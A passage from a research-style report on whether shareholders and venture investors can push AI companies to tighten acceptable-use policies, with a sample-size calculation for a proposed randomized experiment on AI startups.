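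In June 2025, four months after Google dropped its pledge on weapons, Alphabet's shareholders voted down three proposals for reports on AI's risks to free speech, public welfare and human rights, according to Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Rejects Studying AI Risk on Human Rights, Free Speech* (2025). In April 2026 a group of investors sent the company a letter. AI CERTs' *Alphabet Faces Rising AI Shareholder Activism Ahead of June Vote*, which relies on a Reuters report, says investors believed the 2025 change had weakened limits on surveillance and weapons. The board recommended voting against new oversight proposals. No public evidence shows that the letter or any of these votes led Google to change its rules.

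### How far the findings apply to venture capital

A venture investor should find it easier to get a company's attention than BlackRock does. BlackRock owns 3.3% of a company on average and has thousands of companies to follow. A venture fund might own 20% of a startup, follow only 20 companies and have a partner on the board. Venture rounds also usually have a lead investor, which the PRI projects suggest is an advantage. A request from a venture fund might therefore have a larger effect than the climate letter did.

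A venture fund would find it harder to reproduce the threat behind the request. An index provider loses almost nothing by removing a company, but a venture fund that carries out its threat damages its own investment. The fund's threat is therefore much more credible before it invests, when it would lose only one deal by walking away.

The closest equivalent to the climate letter would therefore be a written condition for investment. For example, a fund could announce that it never backs image generators that allow sexual images of real people. A founder could easily meet that condition and would have good reason to believe the announcement. The voluntary codes that venture firms have signed contain nothing so specific. Such a condition would also work partly by selecting which startups the fund backs.

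Publicity helps investors influence startups less than it helps them influence public companies. Karakaş found that companies with a reputation to protect were more likely to make the changes an investor wanted. Most startups are little known, and they don't hold public votes in which a small shareholder can embarrass management. The lack of public votes may matter little, though, because the founders of Alphabet and Meta could defeat any shareholder proposal they disliked.

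Venture funds also have weaker reasons to make such requests. An investor that owns part of nearly every large company suffers when one of them worsens climate change, because the damage reaches the others. A fund with 20 startups bears very little of the harm that one of them does to the public. Asset managers can also gain clients through engagement. Dimson and colleagues found that investors attracted more money after successful engagements, particularly if they had led engagements before. Venture funds probably gain less this way, because limited partners mostly judge them by their returns.

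The climate studies differ from the venture capital case mainly in what the investor wants. The studies test requests that require a company to spend money or effort. Dropping an expensive restriction at a venture investor's request would instead bring in more revenue, so the founder might need little persuading. Startups also depend more on fast growth than large listed companies do, because they need it to raise their next round.

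Bauer and colleagues found that requests on subjects that affected a company's finances succeeded 21.5% of the time, compared with 15.1% for other requests. This is indirect evidence that companies may respond more to requests for looser rules than the climate experiment suggests, but no study has tested such requests.

### How many startups an experiment would need

Researchers could run a similar experiment on AI startups. A group of venture funds would ask a random half of their startups to add a particular ban to their acceptable use policies, and the researchers would check the published policies a year later. The main difficulty would be finding enough startups.

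Suppose the effect is the same size as in the climate experiment, so 15.7% of startups add the ban without a request and 21.0% add it with one. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power) and at most a 5% chance of a false alarm in either direction (a 5% two-sided test). The standard formula for the number of companies in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

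where 1.96 comes from the 5% test, 0.84 from the 80% power, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares. This gives

7.84 × (0.166 + 0.132) / 0.053² ≈ 830,

or about 1,660 startups in total. The main results of the 2021 survey of AI startups covered 160. With 100 startups in each group, an experiment would miss an effect of this size about five times in six, so a negative result from a small study would be very weak evidence that investors have no influence.

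The number changes a great deal with the size of the effect and the starting share.

| Add the ban without a request | Add it with a request | Startups needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 15.7% | 19.7% | about 1,430 |
| 15.7% | 21.0% | about 830 |
| 15.7% | 26.3% | about 230 |
| 50% | 55.3% | about 1,390 |
| 1.5% | 5.9% | about 280 |

If venture investors have twice the influence of the index provider, 230 startups per group would be enough. The researchers should also choose a ban that few startups already have or would soon add anyway, which rules out a ban on malware.

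The climate experiment compared 300 companies with 927 others and found a difference of 5.3 points. Groups of that size gave it only about an even chance of detecting a true difference that large. Statistically significant results from experiments with such low power tend to be inflated by chance, so the real effect may be smaller. If it was 4 points, the startup experiment would need about 1,430 companies per group.

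Funds might also refuse to treat their own startups differently, or founders might compare letters. The researchers would then have to assign whole funds at random, which requires a larger sample because startups with the same investor resemble one another. With 20 startups per fund and a modest correlation of 0.05 between them, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, to about 1,620 startups per group. That is about 80 funds per group, or 160 in total. By comparison, the Responsible Innovation Labs commitments had 35 investors at their launch.

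Even an experiment this large would test only requests for stricter rules. To test requests for looser rules, researchers would have to help investors ask hundreds of startups to remove protections against misuse, and ethics boards are unlikely to approve that. Evidence on such requests will probably have to come from internal documents that lawsuits make public.
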